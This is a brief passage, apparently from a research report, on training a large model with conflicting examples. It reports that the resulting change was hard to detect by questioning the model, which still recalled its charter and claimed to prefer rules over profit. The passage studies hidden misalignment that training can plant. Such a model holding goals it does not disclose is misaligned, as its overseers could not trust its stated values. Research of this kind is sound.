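The conflicting examples were also hard to detect by talking to the model. After training on them, the large model recalled the charter as well as before and still stated a preference for following rules over making a profit.
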